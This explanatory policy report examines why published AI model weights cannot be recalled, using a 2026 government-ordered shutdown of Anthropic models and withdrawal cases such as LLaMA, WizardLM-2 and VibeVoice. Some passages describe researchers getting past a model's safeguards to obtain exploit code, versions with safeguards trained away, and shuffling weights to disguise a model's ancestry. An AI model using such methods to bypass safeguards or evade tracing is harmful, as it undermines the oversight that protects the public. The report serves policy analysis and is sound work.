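# Why published AI model weights cannot be recalled, and what legal duties to stop a model can still require

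## What a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model over a network. Others put the weights on the internet for anyone to download, and then cannot stop the model everywhere because strangers have working copies. Legislators have begun to write bills that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. What such a duty could mean for a published model depends on what the developer can no longer control after publication.

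### What the file is and what it takes to run it

A weights file is a very long table of numbers. To use it, a person needs the model's architecture (the plan of which numbers multiply which, and in what order), a program that carries out the arithmetic, and a machine with enough memory. The program turns the user's text into numbers, repeatedly multiplies and adds them with the weights, and turns the result back into text a fragment at a time. A footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. The developer has no part in any of this, and an ordinary weights file will run without the developer's permission.

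Memory is the main practical limit on running a downloaded model. The amount needed is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits, which is called quantisation, reduces that to about 13.5 gigabytes with some loss of quality, and a good laptop can hold it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in November about running a model of this size, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. A model with a trillion weights still needs some 500 gigabytes after the same rounding, which requires several data-centre chips, though people can rent them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in a 2024 report that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how well legal tools such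 as takedown requests work. Whatever the model's size, someone who downloads it skips training, the most expensive step. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review advised by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

A hosted model runs only on servers that its developer owns, rents or controls through a contract with a partner, so the developer controls every copy. Users send text and get text back, but never receive the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model open source, though people often use that label. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code.

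Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access to models. It starts with models no outsider can access, moves through chat applications, programming interfaces and services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) on the developer's servers, and ends with downloadable weights. Publishing the weights affects control far more than any other step on the scale, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws a red line there.

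### The controls that come with hosting

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release and conclude that the host loses each of these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. The table lists the main powers.

| Control | What a host can do | What is left for a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Scan requests and answers, keep logs, look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing by default |
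| Refusing a user | Close an account, or admit only customers on a list | Anyone with the file can run it and pass it on |
| Limiting rates | Cap the number of requests a user may send | The holder's own hardware sets the only cap |
| Patching safeguards | Add or improve a filter, for all users at once | The developer can offer a better version, and the holder can ignore it |
| Rolling back | Return all users to an earlier version | Old and new versions both stay in circulation |
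| Switching off | Stop serving the model | The copy keeps running |

The developer loses all these powers together because each one acts on requests as they pass through the host's machines, and a person who runs the model at home sends no requests there.

Some copies can still be monitored, because many people use open-weight models through companies that specialise in serving them, and those companies know which models they run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that a developer could arrange some monitoring with these companies. But the serving company controls that monitoring, and a user who dislikes it can run the model elsewhere. A host's controls are also imperfect, because users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, concedes that no provider can currently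 rule them out. A host does, however, have the chance to notice a jailbreak and respond.

Kapoor and colleagues describe five properties that set open models apart:

1. Broader access. The weights are available to a wide public, and limits on who may use them are hard to enforce.
2. Greater customisability. Users can fine-tune, compress or prune the model, and so produce derivatives, models made from another model's weights. They can also train away its safeguards.
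3. Local adaptation and use. People can run the model on their own hardware without sending data to the developer.
4. No way to rescind access. The developer and the download sites can stop further downloads, but they cannot revoke existing copies.
5. No way to monitor or moderate use, especially when people run the model locally.

All five result from the file sitting on the user's machine, so they do not divide neatly into benefits (the first three) and drawbacks (the last two). A hospital that runs the model itself to keep patient records from the developer also prevents the developer from seeing how it uses the model. Some people even defend the inability to rescind access. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire hosted models, which leaves researchers unable to repeat experiments on them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models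 on their own hardware, found members who counted the developer's loss of control as a reason to choose a model, because they wanted one that no company could change or restrict.

Kapoor and colleagues, who argue at length for the benefits of open models, still call the release of weights irreversible. Bengio and colleagues agree, writing that after publication "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". They add that when sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, take a model down, they hinder many casual misusers, but motivated people can still find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere. Developers and platforms have tried such takedowns, and the results support this.

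### The shutdown of June 2026

An episode from the summer of 2026 shows these controls at work. On June 9, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both rest on the same underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

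On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the US government, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a Commerce Department letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of two of its models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Its other models remained available.

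A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasoning, arguing that other public models could do the same.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

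Because Anthropic hosted the models, it was able to switch them off, readmit customers from a list, patch the safeguards and send risky requests to an older model, all without any customer's cooperation. The government needed to write to only one company. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the letter had no interagency review and required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The episode also exposed a weakness in hosting. A host can refuse users only as precisely as it can identify them, so an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone.

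Suppose instead that Anthropic had published the weights on June 9. By the Friday evening, people would have had three days to copy them. Anthropic could still have obeyed the letter to the extent of closing its own service, deleting its download page and asking other sites to remove their copies. Commerce might have sent similar letters to American cloud companies, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still do some good after publication if they target the right chokepoints. But none of these steps would have affected a foreign engineer who already had the file on a private machine. Nor would the new classifier, which screens traffic on Anthropic's servers. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, anyone who downloaded the public version would probably have held something close to the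 restricted one, apart from whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights.

US export regulations exempt software that has already spread widely. Harvard Law Review treats this exemption as a plausible defence for Anthropic even though it hosted the models rather than publishing their weights. The defence would look much stronger if the weights had been on a public website. A weak point in the June order was that people who only send prompts to a model never receive the underlying technology. People who receive the weights probably do, so the same rules may apply most strongly to weights just before their developer publishes them. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) observes that export controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones.

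When Anthropic tested other models on the Amazon researchers' exploit, all of them reproduced it. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, whose Kimi family Zhang counts among the leading open-weight models. The Commerce Department could have made Anthropic withdraw that ability from its own model, but no letter could have removed it from the copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

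### Recall, withdrawal, shutdown duty, release stop

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". "Recalling" is a natural word to use here, but it is misleading because those people never had a copy of the model. Four terms distinguish the possibilities.

A **recall** means getting distributed copies returned, deleted or disabled. A **withdrawal** ends distribution by the original source but leaves existing copies in place. A developer that deletes its download page has withdrawn the model but not recalled it. A **shutdown duty** is a legal obligation to be able to halt a model after deployment, or to halt it when ordered. A **release stop** is a decision or order, made before publication, not to publish a model's weights, or to delay publishing them.

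The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a shutdown duty. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, defends it in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) by comparing it to recalls of contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars, and to an owner's ability to erase a stolen iPhone remotely. The comparison works reasonably well for a hosted model, as events in June showed, but it fails for published weights. Anyone who has the weights can quickly make many copies, which the owner of a defective car cannot do with the car. A stolen phone can be erased remotely only because it connects to a network and accepts instructions from it, whereas a weights file can sit on a machine with no connection. Whether a shutdown duty covers such copies, or only those the developer controls, depends on the law's wording.

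Stopping a model before its release avoids the difficulty because the developer still controls every copy. NTIA made the same point about policy in general, saying that restrictions on the availability of weights work best on models that have not yet been widely released.

### Irreversible does not mean harmful

Any published model can be copied, so a small model that writes limericks is as hard to recall as one that helps people break into power stations. Irreversibility therefore does not settle whether publishing a given model is a bad idea. The harm depends on what the model can do, who uses it, and what those people could have done anyway. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. The June dispute was largely about marginal risk. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 had shown nothing that weaker models could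 not do. If that was right, the argument would have been equally good had the weights been public.

A hosted model can also do serious damage in the days before anyone thinks to turn it off, and if thieves copied its weights, it would be impossible to recall even though the developer never chose to publish them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Irreversibility makes a mistaken judgement about harm harder to correct. A host that underestimates the harm a model can do can correct the error for everyone who uses it, as Anthropic did with its classifier, whereas a developer that has published the weights can only warn people and offer them a better version.

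## Why taking down the download does not recall the model

A developer that regrets publishing a model usually starts by deleting the download page. By then other people have copies, and most of them never intended to defy the developer.

### How copies spread

Developers usually first publish a model's weights on an official Hugging Face page, and often publish the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Someone who wants to try the model copies a short command from the page and runs it. The standard software then downloads the weights and keeps them in a folder on that machine, called the cache, to avoid downloading them again. A person who meant to try the model once therefore has a full copy, perhaps without realising it. If the machine is rented, the copy is on a cloud company's disks and in any backups of them.

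Other people copy the weights deliberately, by uploading them again under their own names or by "forking" the repository on GitHub, which duplicates it in their own account. Some sites mirror popular projects automatically. Companies that sell access to open-weight models load the files onto their own servers. People also share weights through BitTorrent, a system that cuts a file into pieces and has each downloader pass pieces on to others. No central server holds the file, and it stays available as long as the people connected have all the pieces between them. Some developers release weights this way themselves. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which did so with its Mixtral 8x7B model.

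The developer's view of these copies, and its power over them, shrinks with distance from the official page.

| Where a copy sits | What the developer can see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Official repository | Download counts, and sometimes who received a link | Delete it |
| Re-uploads, forks and mirrors | Public pages, if they use a recognisable name | Ask the platform, or send a copyright notice if the copy infringes |
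| BitTorrent | Network addresses of people sharing at that moment | Ask websites to remove links to the torrent |
| Servers of other companies | Services that advertise the model | Ask the company, or enforce a contract if there is one |
| Caches and private disks | Nothing | Appeal to the public, or find and sue individual holders |

Copyright is the developer's main means of compelling a platform to act, and its strength depends on the licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone redistribute the files, so a developer that used one has little basis for objecting when someone does. A more restrictive licence gives the developer more power. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which then removed its modified Llama models from the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

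### The LLaMA leak, March 2023

Meta had an unusually strong legal position when it lost control of its first LLaMA language model, because it had never offered the weights to the public. It announced the model in February 2023 and approved researchers for access case by case. On March 3, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the files spread quickly by torrent, as CyberScoop reported. One person proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

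An independent researcher who goes by shawwn described the next few days in an interview on March 6. The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours to download, but among the partly downloaded files he found the private link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had included it by accident. The link still worked, so he used it to download the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. He was experimenting with the model within about half an hour, and he told everyone about the link.

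Meta shut the link off within two hours. At about 2 a.m., shawwn began copying the files to a Cloudflare storage service. Ninety minutes later he had a complete mirror, and he changed his download script to use it. Storage companies normally charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which can make a popular model expensive to give away, but this service charged nothing for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people then got the model through him.

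Meta responded formally on March 20, seventeen days after the leak. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a contractor asked GitHub to remove shawwn's repository, llama-dl, and alleged that all or most of its forks infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Those repositories mainly shared a script for fetching the weights, so removing them did not affect the torrents or the files on people's disks.

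Meta could not be sure that even the GitHub pages would stay down. In a text posted on GitHub, shawwn set out to draft a counterclaim arguing that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data. Under its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days after a counter notice, then restores the material unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

Meta could probably have identified the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its records, since shawwn thought that each approved researcher had received a separate link. Identifying the leaker might have deterred the next one, but it would not have brought back any copies. Meta told reporters that it would not end its open research practices (Fortune, 2023), and it published the weights of later Llama models itself.

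### WizardLM-2, April 2024

Microsoft acted much faster a year later, when it took down a model its own researchers had published. On April 15, 2024 a Microsoft team announced WizardLM-2, a family of language models. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Within hours Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face. The next day the team apologised in a post reproduced by Android Authority. It said it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a news report that Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication.

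A few hours is little time to download files this large. The model has 141 billion weights, which take up about 282 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading that much takes more than six hours on a home connection of 100 megabits a second, but about 21 minutes at the speed shawwn had got from Meta's servers. Microsoft's quick deletion probably shut out many home users, but several people had already finished downloading the model. They put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

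OctoAI, a company that sold access to open-weight models, had also copied WizardLM-2 to its servers almost as soon as it appeared, and kept offering it after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to swap in other fine-tuned versions later. A search for the name WizardLM-2 could therefore have missed it. OctoAI also observed that the deletion had made the model more popular, with Reddit users clamouring for something they presumed was toxic.

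OctoAI commissioned a toxicity test from another firm, Vijil, in which WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 and the Mistral model it was built on scored 89.46, where higher is better. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish a reassuring score, and the test covered only offensive output. Even so, the episode probably did little harm, but Microsoft did not know that when its researchers published the model. A bad test result would also have come only after publication.

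The model remains easy to find more than two years later. One re-upload, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still public in July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

### VibeVoice, September 2025

The best-documented recent withdrawal is also Microsoft's. In late August 2025 the company released VibeVoice, which turns a script into realistic conversation between up to four speakers and can imitate a voice from a short recording. The larger version, released under the MIT licence, has about 7 billion weights in its language model. On September 4, Microsoft deleted that version and the accompanying code, according to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page of a backup copy. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), a notice dated September 5, says that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

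Microsoft at first described the deletion as temporary, writing that it had disabled the repository until "we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". That statement is still in ivanrdg's *VibeVoice*, a fork of the project, but on its current page Microsoft says only that it removed the text-to-speech code. The company could hardly have met its original condition, because people could keep misusing the copies they had.

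The withdrawal was also partial, because a smaller version stayed on Microsoft's Hugging Face page. In July 2026, the *VibeVoice* collection there showed about 35,000 downloads for that version.

The deleted version came back through a chain of copies. A user called aoi-ot had uploaded the full weights on September 4. By May 2026 the software maker AEmotion Studio had copied that upload into its own mirror, *VibeVoice*, and restored the missing code from a community fork. The company wanted its program to fetch every part from one place, and it maintains that the MIT licence still covers the weights. In August 2026, Bezzam repackaged the model as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* to run with Transformers, the most common software library for open-weight models. A year after Microsoft deleted it, the larger VibeVoice was in some ways easier to run than at its release.

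### The arithmetic of removing every copy

Near-complete success at removing copies can still amount to a failed recall. Suppose a model has *N* copies, each removed with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

$$P(\text{no copy survives}) = p^N.$$

If *p* = 0.99, a far better rate than any developer is likely to reach, the chance of removing every copy is about 90% with 10 copies, 37% with 100, and one in 23,000 with 1,000. With 1,000 copies, an average of ten survive. To have an even chance of removing all 1,000, the developer would have to succeed with each one 99.93% of the time.

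In practice, copies are not removed independently of one another. The 403 LLaMA repositories were removed together because they were on one site and one notice covered them. If 1,000 copies were spread over ten platforms, and each platform removed all of its copies at once with probability 0.99, the chance of removing every copy would again be 90%. Mirrors can also copy a deletion. GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the project on another code-sharing site, marks the large model's weights as "Disabled", as Microsoft's page did.

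Links between copies can raise the chance of removing all of them, but never above the chance of removing the copy that is hardest to remove. If one copy sits on an unplugged disk that the developer has a one in ten chance of ever reaching, the chance of a complete recall is at most 10%, even if every platform in the world cooperates. If only the owner knows about the disk, the chance is close to zero.

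The formula also assumes that removal happens all at once, but people keep making copies while the developer is deleting them. A copy of a weights file is identical to the original, so one surviving copy is enough to restore the rest, as shawwn did in ninety minutes. After the WizardLM team also deleted its older models, ethanc8 (2024) gathered links to surviving copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and asked anyone who had others on a hard disk to upload them.

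### What a withdrawal still achieves

Withdrawing a model can still be useful. Most people do not want a particular model badly enough to search for mirrors. GitHub told NTIA that "the default state is obscurity", even for material posted publicly, and that a model becomes widely available only when people find and share it. A developer that quickly deletes a model nobody has noticed may get rid of it. Such cases would leave little trace, while LLaMA and WizardLM-2 are well known partly because so many people wanted them. The famous cases therefore probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is.

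Withdrawal also takes away the source people trust. ethanc8 had not checked that the mirrors matched the originals and told readers to use them with caution. Someone who kept the original files' checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) can check this, but a newcomer has to trust a stranger's upload, which might be damaged or altered. A cautious company may decide not to use it. Losing the trusted source affects both honest users and people with bad intentions, though the latter may mind less.

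Weak evidence suggests that withdrawing a model reduces its use. One second-hand copy of the large VibeVoice on Hugging Face had three downloads in a month, while the smaller version that Microsoft kept up had tens of thousands. But people who wanted the large model could get it from better-known uploads, and the two versions differ in size and in the hardware they need. A fair test would compare downloads from all sources before and after a withdrawal, with a similar model that stayed up as a control, and none of these episodes provides that comparison. OctoAI's account of the rush for WizardLM-2 suggests that withdrawal can instead increase use, at least for the first few days.

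Marginal risk matters for withdrawals too. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still available for anyone who lost access to the withdrawn model to try.

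All of this concerns whether a model is still easy to get, not whether anyone is still running it. Download counts are poor evidence of use, because a cached copy can run every day for years without another download, and an automated system may download the same model repeatedly but barely use it.

WizardLM-2 remained in use after its withdrawal. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies running many different models, ranked it 240th by weekly use in May 2026. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still offered it that October for 62 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). By May the model was two years old and far behind newer ones, so its age may explain the low rank as well as its withdrawal does.

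No such figures exist for the people who downloaded the model in April 2024 and have run it on their own machines since.

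## Whether a modified copy is still the same model

Many people who download a model change it, and they often publish the result under a new name. An order to stop "the model" therefore has to specify which files it covers. It could cover one particular file, everything derived from that file, or every model with the ability that caused concern. If the definition is narrow, anyone who wants to keep a banned model can change it until the definition no longer fits.

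### What people do to a set of weights

People make derivatives in several ways, and the results differ in how much of the parent they contain. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses models' ancestry to predict their performance, defines a fine-tuned model as one that continues the training of a single parent. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight by a small amount. A merged model instead combines the weights of several parents, most simply by averaging them. For parents *A* and *B*, with weights θ,

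$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

where α is the share given to *A*. Merging needs no training at all, and it works best when the parents share an ancestor, because their weights then still line up.

Compression makes a model smaller, either by quantisation or by removing some of the weights (pruning). A quantised model behaves much like the original model, although its file looks entirely different.

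Other people publish only a small add-on file, called an adapter. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a table of weights *W* alone and learns two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added when the model runs:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter holds about 131,000, or 0.8% of that. An adapter works only with its base model but contains none of that model's weights, so someone can share a modification to a banned model without distributing the model itself.

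Unlike all of these methods, distillation trains a model on another model's outputs and copies none of its weights, so the result is not a derivative of the model it learned from, though it may be a derivative of a different one. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek further trained Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its own R1 model. The resulting models' weights derive from Qwen and Llama, but the models learned much of their reasoning skill from R1. An order against R1 and its derivatives would cover none of them, while an order against Qwen and its derivatives would cover only those built on Qwen.

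### How many descendants there are

Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025 and more than 3 million by the end of November 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family has the most recorded descendants. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or more than 200,000 with every model tagged "Qwen" included. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported more than 170,000 by the end of November, which is roughly consistent with that daily rate.

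Alibaba claimed a much higher figure in August, more than 300,000 derivatives, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses fairly strict rules, counting a derivative only if a tag on its page names its parent, the parent is on the report's list of major language models, and the derivative has more than five downloads. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

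Lambert and Brand also leave out copies merely repackaged to run on home computers. That makes sense for measuring which models developers build on, but a stop order would have to cover those copies. 10a Labs (2026) found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that people had repackaged each model in its sample an average of 2.4 times, and that these copies remain after the original is taken down.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face are related. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Only two of those eighteen had descendants of their own. Other lines of descent on the site were nearly 40 generations long.

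Information about a model's origins gets worse as people modify and republish the model. A derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. The licence had changed in about 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, usually to a less restrictive one, and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Someone who downloads a distant descendant may therefore see a permissive licence and not know that the original developer forbade their intended use.

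All these counts rely on uploaders saying where their models came from, and someone evading a stop order would have no reason to do that. They also miss models that people keep private. But most public models get very little use. In the summer of 2026, 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. An order that reached only the popular derivatives would disrupt a lot of use, at least until people switched to other derivatives.

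### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, one of the developers of Stable Diffusion, published the weights of version 1.5, which makes images from written descriptions, on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked the site to remove them and then withdrew its request. The model ran on home graphics cards, and hobbyists had produced a huge range of variants by the time the official copy disappeared.

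In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links behind Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, included links to known images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where feasible, unless those models had safety measures. The recommendation covered modified versions as well as the original. In August 2024 Runway deleted its official copy of the model without publicly explaining why.

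Other people re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the new copies were widely downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. A model called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4%, and an "archive" copy had another 1.1%. Runway released the model in 2022, so both must have been re-uploads. Their combined share of 3.5% was larger than that of the top-ranked model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%.

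Some of those downloads may have been automatic. Longpre and colleagues try to exclude repeated automatic downloads of old models by ignoring any download made more than a year after a model's creation, but a new upload of an old model passes this filter. Even so, the figures show that the model remained easily available after Runway deleted it.

The deletion did not affect the fine-tuned variants, which contain all the weights they need. Adapters need a base model, but any of the re-uploads could supply it.

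*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable image-model variants made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Many were LoRA adapters, which a person can make in minutes on a good home computer. The variants modified various versions of Stable Diffusion and a newer family called Flux, so not all of them descended from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

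Most of these variants were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. In July, 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face. Civitai sensibly based its ban on what a model depicts, because a ban on every descendant of Stable Diffusion would also have removed variants for drawing landscapes. But under a content rule, someone has to judge each variant, and each site does this separately.

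### Tracing where a model came from

A platform can find exact copies by comparing checksums, but changing a single weight produces a different checksum. To recognise a modified copy, investigators can compare the weights themselves. One simple method treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1\cdot\theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}.$$

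Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of *n* random numbers centred on zero typically score within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of zero, or about 0.00001 for 7 billion numbers. A trained model's weights are not random, but training starts from random values and leaves traces of them, so separately trained models tend to score low against each other. A lightly fine-tuned model scores close to 1 against its parent.

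Someone can defeat this simple comparison without any retraining. The units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so a person can shuffle them. Suppose part of a model computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where *x* is the input and σ is a function applied to each unit separately. If *P* is a shuffle and $P^{T}$ reverses it, then

$$(W_2P^{T})\,\sigma(PW_1x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

A model whose units have been shuffled gives exactly the same answers as the original, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Investigators can match the two models' units by comparing how they react to the same inputs.

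Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tried both approaches in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their tests for undisguised models identified every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, including pairs in which one model had been trained much further. Their test for disguised models, which matched units by behaviour, still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does not hide a model's ancestry, though enough retraining will eventually erase it.

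Working out exactly which model descends from which is harder than showing that two models are related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each model has one parent and that no generation is missing, so it does not handle merges or private intermediate versions. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests merged models and adapters, but for large language models it uses pairs of siblings in place of grandparents and grandchildren, so those results are weaker evidence about long lines of descent.

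*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that high accuracy scores in this field can also mislead, because most pairs of models are unrelated. Among 100 models there are 9,900 possible parent-child pairs, but at most 99 are real if each model has no more than one parent. A method that always answered "unrelated" would be right at least 99% of the time without finding any derivatives.

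Before publishing a model, developers can also prepare to trace it later. They can train in a fingerprint, such as an odd answer to a secret question, and then check a suspicious online service by asking that question, without seeing its weights. They can also try to make the model leave a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in its text or images. Both are easier to remove than signs of ancestry in the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users can strip out labelling built into a model by fine-tuning it, editing its weights or changing how they run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) add in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that people can also forge such signals. A forged watermark could make output from a permitted model look as if it came from a banned one.

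Even a perfect test of ancestry works only if investigators have the weights or can at least send the model questions, and neither is possible with a copy on a private machine. When they find a match on Hugging Face or at a cloud company, they can show the company what it is hosting and ask it to act, but someone who controls the machine still has to switch the model off.

### Cases that strain any definition

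A lightly tuned model is nearly identical to its parent, but that similarity doesn't settle whether an order against the parent should cover it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release. An order that left those versions out would be close to useless. But a version tuned to write better Welsh may be just as similar to the parent, and so may a version in which the developer has fixed the fault that led to the order. An order covering all descendants would ban the fixed version too.

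Merges are harder. Suppose *A* is banned, *B* is allowed, and both are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, θ₀. Write Δ for what each one's fine-tuning changed. The merged model is then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\alpha\,\Delta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_B.$$

The merged model closely resembles *A*, *B* and the base, so a general similarity score provides little evidence of whether it contains anything from *A*. An investigator who has both *A* and the base can instead subtract the base from the merged model and measure how much of Δ<sub>A</sub> remains. If the changes that produced *A* and *B* are roughly unrelated, this gives an estimate of α.

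The order would still have to specify how much of *A* is too much. If any trace counts, the order could cover models that have almost nothing to do with *A*. For example, after ten rounds of half-and-half merging with related models that don't derive from *A*, *A*'s share of the changes is below 0.1%. If the limit is 10%, people can keep merging until *A*'s share is below it. A limit based on share of the weights also wouldn't track ability, since a small part of *A*'s changes may carry over most of a dangerous skill, or none of it.

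A heavily retrained model may still be traceable to its original when that ancestry no longer indicates what it can do. If a company turned a banned model into a narrow medical tool, the original ability might be gone or merely hard to bring out, and only testing could show which. Someone could also train a harmless model into a dangerous one, and an order against other models' descendants would not cover it.

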